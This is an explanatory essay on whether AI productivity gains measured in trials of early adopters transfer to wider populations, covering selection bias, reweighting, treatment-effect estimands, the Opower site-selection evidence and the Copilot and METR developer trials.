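# Whether AI productivity and capability gains measured among early adopters carry over to typical use

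## Uplift, early adopters and the three settings results are applied to

Uplift is the change in what a person or group achieves with an AI system compared with a stated alternative, such as working with ordinary internet search. Researchers have measured it in software development, customer service, legal work, academic research and biology, usually by giving some people access to an AI system and withholding it from others. Companies, forecasters and governments use the results to make decisions about people who weren't studied. Participants tend to be volunteers, staff of firms that agreed to host a study, or people who already liked the tools, so the gain measured among them may be larger or smaller than the gain among other people.

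Suppose a software company employs 1,000 programmers and wants to know how much time an AI coding assistant would save. It asks for volunteers and gets 100. It randomly gives 50 of them the assistant and sets all 100 the same task. The task takes an average of 8 hours with the assistant and 10 without it. The finance director then cuts the hours budgeted for all 1,000 programmers by a fifth. The trial may be sound, but the director is assuming that the 900 programmers who didn't volunteer would save as much time as the 100 who did, and the company has no data on any of the 900.

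### What a randomised trial measures

The company in this example ran a randomised controlled trial. The 50 programmers with the assistant are the treatment group, and the other 50 are the control group. Each programmer has two possible times for the task, Y(1) with the assistant and Y(0) without it. The effect on that programmer is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because nobody can do the same task for the first time twice. The average treatment effect is the mean of this difference over a defined group. Drawing lots makes it possible to estimate this average because, apart from chance, the two groups will be alike in skill, patience and anything else that affects speed. The gap of 2 hours between their mean times is therefore an estimate of the average saving.

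The trial's figure of 2 hours is the average saving for the 100 volunteers, not for all 1,000 programmers. If the other 900 would save only half an hour each, the average for all 1,000 would be 0.65 hours, about a third of the trial's figure. It could also be higher than 2 hours, if the volunteers happened to be fast programmers with little time left to save.

Being offered a tool is also different from using it. Suppose 10 of the 50 programmers in the treatment group never open the assistant. Take-up, the share of people given access who use the tool, is 80%. Comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not gives the intention-to-treat effect, which includes the 10 non-users in the average. If the offer did nothing for those 10, an average saving of 2 hours across all 50 means an average of 2.5 hours for the 40 who used the assistant. Volunteers for an AI trial presumably open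 the tool more often than colleagues who receive it in a company-wide email, so the average gain per programmer offered the tool could shrink in a wider rollout even if the assistant helped each user just as much.

Such a result has internal validity if the AI system caused the difference between the groups, and external validity if the effect holds for other people, tasks and settings. Internal validity suffers when control-group members use a chatbot on their phones, or when the developer updates the model halfway through the trial. The trial sample is the people, tasks and workplaces studied, and the target population is those to which someone applies the result. A gain transfers when it is about the same in both. Randomisation protects internal validity but not external validity, because it only assigns people who have already joined the trial to groups.

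Current practice reflects this. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies, and discussed 16 studies with them. Fifteen of the 16 were randomised trials with an AI group and a control group. The smallest had under 20 participants, the largest nearly 5,000, and the median was 110. Recruitment was another matter: most teams took whom they could get, through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach. (The interviewers had a similar difficulty. They found their experts largely by referral, and only one came from an AI company.)

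*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses of "uplift". The UK's AI Safety Institute has used it for the help AI might give to bad actors, and OpenAI for changes in performance from one model version to the next. To many readers the word also implies an improvement, but in the neutral sense a measured uplift can be zero or negative, and some trials have found that people did worse with AI.

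### Who adopts early

The term "early adopter" comes from research on farming. Iowa's agricultural experiment station released hybrid corn in 1928, and in 1943 Bryce Ryan and N. C. Gross published a study of how the seed had spread from a few farmers to their neighbours. Everett Rogers, a rural sociologist, later used standard deviations from the mean to divide the bell-shaped curve of adoption dates into five groups: innovators, early adopters, early majority, late majority and laggards. *The Somewhat Flawed Theoretical Foundation of the Extension Service* (2003) traces this history. Bohlen, Coughenour and colleagues, a committee that included Rogers, described the groups for farm advisers in the bulletin *Adopters of New Farm Ideas*. They put innovators at about one farmer in forty and early adopters at one in eight. The farmers who adopted first had more schooling and higher incomes, were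 more willing to borrow, and ran larger and more efficient farms. In one of the studies the committee drew on, innovators and early adopters averaged 38 years of age and laggards 55. Yields measured on the first farms to plant a new seed would therefore have reflected good farming as well as the seed itself.

An early adopter of AI is any person or organisation that takes up the tools well before most others in its field. Early adopters differ from their colleagues in skill, among other things. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed about 20,000 US workers in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). The share who used AI in their jobs every month was 74% among people with a graduate degree and 30% among high school graduates. Education is a crude measure of skill at the job, and an even cruder one of skill with AI, but a gap this large makes it unlikely that users and non-users are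 otherwise alike.

Motivation also differs. In the same survey, 51% of monthly users thought AI was making people in their line of work more productive, compared with only 10% of other workers. The survey doesn't show whether belief led to use, use led to belief, or the two groups have jobs that AI suits to different degrees. Early adopters' enthusiasm is not a dependable forecast either. A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reported by TechInformed (2026), found that the reasons early-adopting businesses gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

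In a Gallup survey, employees most often used AI for writing, research and problem-solving, but those who used it for coding and automation reported the largest productivity gains (Kemp, 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). A study made up mostly of programmers therefore measures AI in the uses where people say it helps most.

Employers matter at least as much as personal temperament in AI adoption. *Pathways to "Evidence-Informed" Policy and Practice* cites Greenhalgh and colleagues' argument that organisations and their surroundings shape the spread of new practices more than individual adoption style does. The AI surveys fit that view. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a running tracker of US employees, shows that in organisations with AI tools, people who strongly agree that their manager supports AI use are 1.7 times as likely as others to use it a few times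 a week or more. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports that AI users are more likely to hold good jobs already. Lazer and colleagues found that only about a third of AI users had received formal training from their employer, and that those who had were more likely to report saving time.

These traits tend to occur together. A volunteer from a well-run technology firm is likely to be educated and enthusiastic, to write a lot of code and to have a manager's support. A trial that recruits only such people cannot show which of these traits the gain depends on.

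### How uneven use is

The distinction between early adopters and everyone else matters because people use AI in different ways. In the United States, where surveys are most frequent, AI use is now common but heavy use is not. According to Gallup, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year as of August 2026, 32% used it at least a few times a week, and 16% used it daily. Daily users are thus about as large a minority as Bohlen and colleagues' innovators and early adopters, who together made up about 15% of farmers. Daily use is most common in technology (44% of employees), finance (29%) and professional services (24%), and ranges from 8% to 17% in the other seven industries that Gallup tracks.

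AI's share of work is even smaller when measured in hours. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey from May 2026. It found that 45.2% of employed adults under 65 had used generative AI for their jobs, but that AI accounted for only 6.3% of total work hours. The reported benefits are also concentrated in a small group. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, the 9% of workers who said AI saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain, because they are based on workers' own estimates and the online panel was not a random sample.

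Counts of firms give lower figures. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in December that 25.0% of US business establishments use AI, with computing and publishing firms above 60%. The number comes from the Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey. The Bureau's own summary of that survey, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026), put the national rate at 19.8% in early May, with about 14% in retail and 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. Readings from before November 2025 are not comparable with these because the survey question then covered AI "in producing goods or services", and it now covers any business function.

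The findings that a quarter of businesses and half of employees use AI are compatible. A count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank, and large firms are more likely to adopt AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, put the share of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 at 18%, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Staff also use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it. Adoption is often shallow, with 57% of the firms that used AI doing so in three or fewer business functions.

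Anyone asking what AI does for "a typical worker" therefore has to choose between the typical employee, who uses AI occasionally or never, and the typical user, who has a different kind of job.

### Three target populations

Results from uplift studies end up in arguments about three populations, which have little in common.

Economists apply results to ordinary workplaces when they estimate national productivity, and companies do so when they budget for a rollout. The people in these workplaces include nurses, shop managers and the 47% of US employees who use AI at work less than a few times a year, if at all. Take-up matters as much as the gain per user, because a tool that most people don't use adds little to the total.

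To estimate how much AI speeds up AI research, a forecaster needs to know how much more research staff get done with it at frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models. What happens in retail doesn't matter for this estimate. The research staff are few and highly skilled. They write code and run experiments, work beside the people who build the tools, and may have models that nobody outside the company can use. No national survey singles them out, and Gallup's figure for the technology industry averages them with a far larger and more varied workforce.

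When a developer or government decides whether a model is safe to release, the relevant users are people who might misuse it, for instance to build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The decision may rest on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed aimed at least in part to assess this kind of misuse. Their teams had to use stand-ins because they could not recruit real attackers, and several of the experts doubted how realistic the tasks were. The average gain may also be the wrong measure. If a model is decisive for one volunteer in 100 and useless to the rest, the average gain will look small, but a safety assessor would still worry about that one volunteer.

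A trial on experienced programmers who use AI every day and work on code they know well is a poor guide to American workers in general, whose occupations, habits and probably employers are different. It is a much better guide to research staff at an AI company, though still an imperfect one, since research also involves choosing what to test and waiting for computations to finish. It is no guide at all to a would-be poisoner with a chemistry degree. Calling the sample "biased" therefore means nothing until somebody names the population that the result is supposed to describe. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that every study state the population, task, organisational context and AI set-up for which its findings should hold, and what further evidence would be needed to extend them.

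It also matters what point in time a result is applied to. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people conflate how well users do with AI now with how well they would do a few years after a model's launch, when they are much better at using it. Practised users are a poor sample for the first question but may be the best available for the second, provided that practice is what sets them apart. If they gain more because they write code for a company that trains and supports them, other users will not catch up through time alone.

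## How selection changes a measured gain

The average gain measured in a trial carries over to other people unless the volunteers gain more or less from AI than people who don't take part. Volunteers who are younger and better paid than their colleagues don't distort the result if they save just as much time with AI. The error from selection is larger when people's gains are more strongly correlated with their chances of taking part.

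### The covariance formula

Let τ be a person's gain from AI and π the probability that this person enters the study. E[τ] is the mean gain over everybody in the target population. In the study, people turn up in proportion to π, so apart from chance the average gain there is

E[τπ] / E[π].

The covariance of the two quantities, Cov(τ, π), measures how far they rise and fall together. It equals E[τπ] − E[τ]E[π]. Substituting this into the expression above gives

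sample average − population average = Cov(τ, π) / E[π].

In a hypothetical company, 20% of the staff are AI enthusiasts who would gain 30% from an assistant, and the other 80% would gain 5%. The average gain over all staff would be 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10%. Enthusiasts join the company's trial with probability 0.56 and everyone else with probability 0.06, so 16% of the staff take part and 70% of the participants are enthusiasts. The average gain in the trial is therefore 22.5%, which is 12.5 percentage points above the average for all staff. This gap equals the covariance between gain and probability of joining, divided by the participation rate (2.0 / 0.16 = 12.5).

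Now suppose that most enthusiasts refuse to join because they hear that half of the participants will have to work without AI, a problem the evaluator METR ran into with software developers. Enthusiasts take part with probability 0.04 and the others with probability 0.19. Again 16% of the staff join, but only 5% of the participants are enthusiasts, and the measured gain is 6.25%. The covariance is now −0.6, and the error is −3.75 percentage points.

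Both versions have the same staff, tool and number of participants, and the random assignment is sound in both. But the measured gain is more than twice the true average in one trial and less than two thirds of it in the other. Knowing that 16% of the staff volunteered doesn't help to tell whether a trial overestimates or underestimates the average gain, because that depends on which staff didn't volunteer.

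The formula does not include the number of participants, so a larger trial that recruits in the same way only narrows the margin of error around the same wrong figure. Doubling everyone's probability of joining doesn't help either, because the covariance and E[π] both double. The error shrinks only if recruiters bring in more of the people who were staying out.

Selection on gains, where people's expected benefit affects how likely they are to take part, is one possible cause of the error. The error can also arise when no one acts on expected benefit. For example, a manager who nominates the most reliable staff for a pilot can produce the same covariance without considering their gains, if reliable people happen to get more out of the tool.

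### Reweighting and its two conditions

An analyst who knows how the sample differs from the target population can correct the average by giving under-represented people more weight. Each participant's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the trial where 70% of participants were enthusiasts, each enthusiast gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, and everyone else gets 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.67. In the trial with too few enthusiasts, the weights are 4 for enthusiasts and 0.84 for everyone else. The weighted average gain is 10% in both trials.

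The correction worked because the analyst knew who was an enthusiast. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) gives two general conditions for such a correction. The first, external unconfoundedness, is that people in the sample have the same average gain as people outside it with the same measured traits. The second, external overlap, is that people with every combination of those traits in the target population have some chance of being in the sample.

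External unconfoundedness is an assumption about gains, not performance. The correction still holds if volunteers were already faster than their colleagues, as long as AI speeds up both groups by the same amount.

Companies rarely record enthusiasm, so an adjustment has to rely on something they do record, such as age. Suppose half of the staff in the example are under 35, and enthusiasts make up 30% of the younger half and 10% of the older half, which makes age a good predictor of enthusiasm. The biased trial shows a gain of 25% among younger participants and about 17.7% among older ones, and weighting the two age groups equally gives 21.4%. The true gain is 10% and the unadjusted estimate was 22.5%, so the adjustment removes only about a tenth of the error. Most participants in each age group are still enthusiasts, and weighting by age cannot change that.

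Overlap fails when some type of person is missing from the study altogether. If none of the unenthusiastic 80% had joined, there would be no one to give the larger weight to, and the analyst would have to guess that group's gain or estimate a range for it. Having very few participants from a group is also a problem. If two participants out of a hundred represent four fifths of the workforce, the estimate depends mostly on those two people's results, and an unusual week for either could distort it.

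Studies of AI often report participants' age, experience and job title, which are easy to collect. A table showing that the sample resembles the workforce on all three does not establish whether those traits determine the size of the gain.

### Being offered a tool, using it, and adopting it next

Selection continues after people join a trial, because some of those given the tool don't use it. The intention-to-treat effect includes these non-users, so it is the gain a company could expect from making the same offer to similar people, if take-up is the same.

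To isolate the effect of use, researchers usually rely on a result from *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994). In the programmers' trial, the average saving was 2 hours and take-up was 80%. If 10% of the control group also used an assistant, through private accounts, random assignment implies that about 10% of all the programmers would use AI in either group, 20% would never use it, and 70% would use it only if the company provided it. Assignment changes nothing for programmers who always or never use AI, so the whole 2-hour difference must come from the 70%, whose average saving is 2 / 0.7, or about 2.9 hours.

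This figure is the local average treatment effect, the mean gain among people whose use of the tool depends on the assignment. The calculation assumes that the assignment affects the outcome only through use of the tool, which would be false if the treatment group also got a training course that helped its non-users. It also assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the assignment encourages, for instance by using AI only when the company withholds it. If some people did, their gains could cancel out those of the others, and the trial could show no difference even though AI helped everybody. Neither assumption is directly testable, and randomisation alone does not guarantee the first.

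Imbens and Angrist illustrate the idea with the Vietnam-era draft lottery, which randomly assigned American men numbers by date of birth and called up low numbers first. Comparing the later earnings of men with low and high numbers shows how service affected the earnings of those who served because their number was low. Men who would have volunteered anyway do not contribute to this estimate.

In an AI trial, the people who would use a chatbot regardless of assignment are probably the keenest, and the local average effect excludes them. As AI becomes more common, more of the control group will have their own access, and the remaining 70% that the average covers will become a smaller and probably more reluctant group. Two trials of the same tool a few years apart could then find different gains because their averages cover different people.

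Heckman and Vytlacil (2005), in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, provide a way to relate all these averages to one another. They line people up by their reluctance to take up a treatment, from 0 for the most willing to 1 for the least. Cornelissen, Dustmann and colleagues (2016), in *From LATE to MTE*, an introduction for applied economists, call this quantity "resistance". A person adopts when the encouragement they face, from a low price or a helpful employer for example, is at least as great as their resistance. The marginal treatment effect at resistance u is the average gain of people at that point in the line:

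MTE(u) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | resistance = u].

Heckman and Vytlacil define the marginal treatment effect separately for each set of measured traits, so u covers only the reluctance those traits don't explain. The other measures are averages of this curve over different ranges of u. The average treatment effect covers the full range from 0 to 1, and a local average treatment effect covers the range for people who adopted because of the encouragement.

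Suppose the gain falls steadily from 20% for the keenest person to zero for the most reluctant, so that MTE(u) = 20 − 20u, and that 30% of the population has adopted so far.

| Group | Average gain |
|---|---|
| The 30% who have adopted | 17% |
| The next person to adopt | 14% |
| Those who would join if adoption rose from 30% to 50% | 12% |
| The whole population | 10% |
| The 70% who have not adopted | 7% |

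All five figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 17% is relevant to a company deciding whether to keep its licences, and the 14% to one deciding whether to buy a few more. The adopters' average gain is 7 points above the population's, a difference Heckman and Vytlacil call a sorting gain. Even an accurate survey of current users would give the 17%.

The curve can also slope upwards or be flat. Cornelissen and colleagues point out that if college mainly brings everyone up to the same level, the students who start lowest gain the most from attending. AI could work similarly, with hesitant beginners gaining more than keen experts. People may also hold back for reasons that have little to do with their gain, such as price or an employer's ban. If nobody knows their own gain, or nobody acts on it, the curve is flat and all five figures in the table are equal. Heckman and Vytlacil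 report that research on schooling, job training and migration commonly finds that the curve is not flat, though most of that evidence depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions.

A trial that gives the tool to some people and not to others measures one average gain, over a limited range of willingness to adopt. Measuring how the gain changes between eager and reluctant adopters requires an incentive that varies by degrees, such as a licence offered at several randomly chosen prices. Even then, using those results to forecast a wider rollout requires assuming that the rollout won't change each person's gain. That is doubtful for AI at work, because colleagues teach each other and developers replace the models every few months.

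### What ten trials predicted about the next 101

Organisations also choose whether to take part. Site selection bias follows the same covariance formula, with τ now the average gain at a site and π the probability that the site hosts a study. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation for hardening of the carotid artery in the neck, which accepted only surgeons and hospitals with experience of the procedure and low death rates. The operation did well, and its use nearly doubled. Later research found significantly higher mortality at hospitals that had not been in the trials, and drugs might have been better for some patients.

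Measuring this bias directly requires many sound trials of the same treatment at different sites, and such trials hardly ever exist. Allcott found them at Opower, which sent households a two-page letter on behalf of their electricity supplier. The letter compared a household's electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and gave tips for saving energy. By February 2013, Opower had run 111 randomised trials with 58 utilities and 8.6 million households. The letters were much the same everywhere, and only about 0.6% of recipients in an average programme opted out during the first year. Differences in results between sites therefore had little to do with variation in the letters or with household self-selection.

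Allcott treated the first ten sites, with 508,000 households, as the evidence available to a policymaker and tried to predict the results at the other 101. The letters cut electricity use by an average of 1.71% at the first ten sites and 1.26% at the later ones, so applying the early figure to the later sites would have overstated the saving by about a third.

Allcott used two standard methods to adjust for the household traits that mattered, but both predicted savings that were too high, even though the early data seemed well suited to adjustment. The data included each household's electricity use relative to its neighbours, its income and education, the size and age of the house, and whether it had electric heating or a pool. Reweighting the early households to resemble the later ones gave a prediction 0.41 percentage points too high. A linear model, which assumes that each trait adds or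 subtracts a fixed amount, overshot by 0.66 points and did worse than no adjustment. Electrically heated homes had saved about one point more than others in the early trials and were three times as common at the later sites, so the model predicted that savings would rise, but they fell. In a national programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

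Predictions for individual sites did not correlate positively with the results. The detailed household data failed because much of the selection was between utilities, and data on households within ten early sites contain little information about differences between utilities. Areas with richer and more environmentally minded customers were more likely to adopt the programme early, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked, and had smaller effects when they joined. When Allcott added utility characteristics, they accounted for just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites, but most of the decline remained unexplained.

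Some of the selection was deliberate. Utilities often began with heavy users, who had more electricity to save. When a utility expanded the programme, its next site did 0.09 points worse on average than the one before. But Opower and its first partners had little idea which utilities would see the largest effects. The founders approached 50 to 100 utilities to get their first ten, starting with people they already knew, and took whoever agreed. Hosts for many AI trials are recruited in much the same way.

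Some selection pushed the early results downwards. Large utilities were more likely to sign up but tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because people in cities are less likely to know the neighbours the letter compares them with. Allcott also explains that negative site selection could arise more generally because an organisation eager to test new programmes may already run several good ones, leaving a new one less to add. A software firm with excellent tools and processes might get less from an AI assistant for this reason.

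Adding more sites reduced the error slowly. Adjusting for the utilities' characteristics was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, and even with more sites it was less accurate than choosing sites at random. Averaging a modest number of sites drawn at random from the 111 gave a better estimate than averaging a much larger number of the earliest to join.

Neither the direction nor the size of the bias found with Opower's energy letters carries over to AI tools. But the result does undermine a common defence of early findings, that several independent trials agree. Ten sound trials around the country, each with thousands of households, mispredicted later results in the same direction.

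### When a willing site is a poor guide

Opower's first utilities mostly did not know how well the letters would work for them. Selection could be stronger where a site's managers can roughly predict a treatment's effect and have something to lose if it goes badly. Ahlin (2023), in *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings*, argues that in this situation a randomised trial may estimate the average effect less accurately than simply comparing organisations that have adopted the treatment with those that haven't.

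Comparing adopters with non-adopters has two sources of error. Adopters may gain more than the average site would, and they may also have differed from non-adopters before they adopted. A trial within one willing organisation removes the second error because it compares people at the same site. But if the organisation agreed to the trial because it expected to gain, the first error remains. Repeating the trial elsewhere may not help, since every new host has also agreed to take part. Economists routinely object to this selection in observational studies, where it threatens internal validity, but it gets less attention in trials, where it affects external validity.

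Removing one of two errors can make an estimate worse, because the two can partly cancel out. One of Ahlin's examples is an accounting system that would bring every firm to the same level of efficiency. Suppose 25 of 100 firms process 70 invoices a day, the other 75 process 110, and the new system would bring all of them to 105. The weak firms would gain 35 and the strong ones would lose 5, so the average effect across all firms would be a gain of 5. Only the weak firms are willing to try the system. A trial at any of them would show a gain of 35, which is 30 too high. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would give 105 − 110 = −5, which is 10 too low.

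In this example, the trial measures the gain of the willing firms exactly, and the plain comparison happens to equal the effect on the unwilling ones. The larger group's effect is closer to the average. Ahlin shows that with this kind of difference between sites, the trial is more biased than the comparison whenever fewer than half of the sites would agree to it. Pessimism tends to increase the trial's bias relative to the comparison's, because when most managers distrust a treatment, those who accept it are unusual and those who refuse are more typical. But the less biased estimate is not always more useful. The comparison in the example is closer to the true average effect but has the wrong sign, so it would lead an average firm to reject a system that helps firms on average.

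Ahlin also describes limits to the argument. If sites start from the same level and differ only in how well the treatment suits them, the trial and the plain comparison are equally biased. If a trial is cheap, affects few people and teaches the host something useful, nearly every site may agree to it, and then its result is unbiased for the whole population. Ahlin's claim that neither method is better in general rests on a model, and Ahlin notes that none of the existing empirical studies of site selection clearly involves a risky treatment.

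Allcott found that predicting a site's result from randomised trials at other sites gave smaller errors than estimating it from non-experimental data at the site itself. But the energy letters put little at risk for a utility, so this does not refute Ahlin. An optional AI writing assistant carries similarly little risk for a firm. A system that answers customers without supervision is closer to the gamble Ahlin has in mind, so results from firms that volunteered to host it deserve more suspicion.

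### Adopters compared with an experiment

Most companies that want to know what an AI tool does for their staff have no trial, so they use usage records to compare employees who took up the tool with employees who didn't. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, tested how well such comparisons work, using data from their employer, Microsoft. In December 2022, Windows users could switch on a new feature in their settings. For two weeks, Microsoft also switched it on for a random selection of devices whose owners had not done so. The experiment provides a benchmark for checking the comparison of voluntary adopters with other users. Microsoft has not disclosed what the feature was, and nothing in the paper suggests that it involved AI.

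Only 4.5% of devices in the voluntary sample had the feature on. Their owners used them more often and more intensively than other people did, much as early adopters of AI tend to be heavier users of technology. Young and Dillon compared adopters with non-adopters on two measures of device performance, a general one and one that the feature was meant to change. On both, the raw difference had the same sign as the experimental result but differed from it by a meaningful margin.

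Young and Dillon then adjusted for each device's characteristics and how its owner used it. To do this, they first dropped the 32% of devices for which adopters and non-adopters had too little in common, then tuned their machine-learning models to predict adoption and performance as well as possible. For the general measure, the adjusted estimates matched the experiment. With badly tuned models, the adjusted estimate was no better than the raw difference.

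No method came close to the experimental result for the outcome that the feature targeted. The best estimate was a 54% reduction in the probability of that outcome, compared with 43% in the experiment. The recorded traits hardly predicted this outcome among devices with the feature, and Young and Dillon suspect that the data lacked an important trait. Part of the gap may also be a real difference in effect, since the experiment covered only people who had chosen not to switch the feature on.

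A standard robustness check did not reveal the problem. The check calculates how strong an unmeasured trait would have to be to reduce the estimated effect to zero. Here, the trait would have had to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both adoption and outcome. That is good evidence that the feature had an effect, but not that the estimate was the right size. For the general measure, the estimate was correct, but the same check suggested that it was fragile because the effect was so small.

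The adopters' data did rank groups of devices correctly. The group with the largest reduction in the experiment, 46 percentage points, also had the largest estimated reduction among adopters, 56 points. The estimates were furthest off for the group with the smallest effect, where the reduction was 23 points in the experiment and an estimated 41 among adopters.

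## Developer trials and the people and tasks missing from them

Microsoft could test its Windows feature without recruiting anybody, because it simply switched the feature on. A trial of an AI coding assistant needs programmers who agree to do some work without it. It also needs tasks, which either the researchers or the programmers have to choose. The best-known results range from a 56% cut in the time a task takes to a 19% increase, and the people and tasks behind those two figures differ at least as much as the tools do. (A 50% cut in task time is the same as working twice as fast.)

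### One set task in 2022

GitHub Copilot suggests lines and whole functions while a programmer types. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested it in May and June 2022, just before its general release. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. The researchers recruited 95 programmers through Upwork, a site for freelancers. Most of those who finished were aged 25 to 34 and came from India or Pakistan.

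Every participant had to write a toy web server in JavaScript. The program had to read a request for a page and return either the page or the right error code. Participants started with skeleton code, a written specification and 12 automatic tests that they could read, and timing stopped when their program passed all 12. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

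Thirty-five of the 45 people in the Copilot group and 35 of the 50 in the control group finished the task. They took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). The four slowest programmers, who all took more than 300 minutes, were in the control group, but the result held when they were excluded. The averages don't include people who dropped out, so if the extra dropouts in the control group were slow programmers, the comparison understates how much time Copilot saved on this task.

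The task is a bigger obstacle to applying the figure elsewhere. The programmers wrote a small program from scratch, so they had no old code to understand and no colleagues to satisfy, and the tests defined what counted as finished. Peng and colleagues wrote that the benefit might vary with the task and that they had not examined code quality. They also noted that Americans in computing and mathematical jobs earned $465 billion in 2021, and that a 55.8% gain across that whole population would have a notable effect on economic growth. That extrapolation assumes that a result from 70 freelancers writing one toy server holds across the profession.

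### Sixteen developers and their own work

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, let programmers bring their own work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on their project for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour for tasks they wanted to do anyway.

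Each developer listed tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. Every developer therefore worked under both conditions, so the comparison could not be skewed by a fast programmer being assigned to one group. Setting the list before the toss also prevented a distortion found in studies that count lines of code or completed tasks, since AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or splitting one task into several.

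On AI tasks, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. On no-AI tasks, they could not use generative AI. They recorded their screens and logged their working time, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, at about two hours each. By chance the AI tasks were somewhat harder, judging by the forecasts, so Becker and colleagues compared tasks of similar expected length. Their model was

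log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time the task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the forecast time without AI, and ε is everything else. The proportional change in task time is e^β − 1. The estimate of β was about 0.17, which means that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Without the adjustment for difficulty the increase would have been 34%.

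Neither the developers nor outside experts predicted the slowdown. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Becker and colleagues also described the design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who on average forecast savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. (Peng and colleagues' freelancers had instead underestimated their gain, guessing 35%.) Developers could ignore the AI whenever they chose, so a rational user should have done no worse with it than without it. They may have kept using a tool that slowed them down because they wrongly believed it was saving them time, but some also said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% of the developers continued to use Cursor after the trial.

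Developers still predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, and they had some idea of where AI would help. AI caused no slowdown on tasks where they forecast savings of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. They expected far too much from AI on average, but they ranked tasks roughly correctly by how well AI would do on them. In the later trial, a developer who withheld the tasks that looked best for AI was therefore probably withholding tasks on which it does relatively well.

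### How far the slowdown reaches

The 16 developers knew their code about as well as anyone could. Their projects averaged 1.1 million lines and were about ten years old, and much of what contributors to such projects need to know isn't written down. Developers lost more time on the kinds of task they rated themselves expert at and on tasks they could complete from memory. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of them read every line of AI code they used, and more than half often had to make major changes to it. Most of the projects also require contributions to meet high standards of style, testing and documentation, so working code was not enough. None of these difficulties arise with a toy web server, and Becker and colleagues point out that AI models have probably seen many similar programs in training.

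One participant is the only active maintainer of jsdom, a web browser engine written in JavaScript, and has maintained it since 2012. The maintainer spent about 31 hours over several weekends on 19 small tasks. Cursor's agent could quickly produce tests for known bugs, but it ignored the conventions in neighbouring files and added needless comments, so the maintainer had to check each batch and improve the prompt. When implementing a published web standard, the models tended to rely on their memory of older standards. One produced long justifications for a constant that was not in the standard. The tasks done without AI were duller but went quickly, with the screen recorder running and no distractions. The maintainer found repetitive work more fun with AI, which may help explain why people can think AI has saved them time when it has slowed them down.

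A single developer's data are weak evidence about that developer. Another participant, Ruben Bloom, wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the interval for his tasks ran from 200% slower to 40% faster. He accepted the overall result but objected to the generalisations people might draw from it. Three quarters of the developers appear to have lost time, but that share is also uncertain because each developer did only around 15 tasks.

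Critics mostly attributed the slowdown to lack of practice. All but one of the developers had used chatbots before, but only 44% had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues gave everyone a short training session and found that people with earlier Cursor experience lost about as much time as beginners. The slowdown also didn't shrink over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours seemed to work about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and the estimate for the two together was roughly zero, though two people are too few to show whether long practice helps. The jsdom maintainer, who had little experience of agents, doubted that inexperience was the main problem and thought that running several agents in parallel would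 speed up work more than getting better at working with one.

Becker and colleagues wrote that their results were consistent with large time savings on new projects or unfamiliar code, and did not show what AI does for most developers. They also saw a risk of selection bias, because people who rely heavily on AI might refuse to join a trial that takes it away for half of their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one developer said afterwards that they were unlikely to join another such trial for that reason.

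### The second trial

In August 2025 METR began another trial with newer tools and more developers. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work on a task for long stretches with little supervision. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and said they no longer trusted the method.

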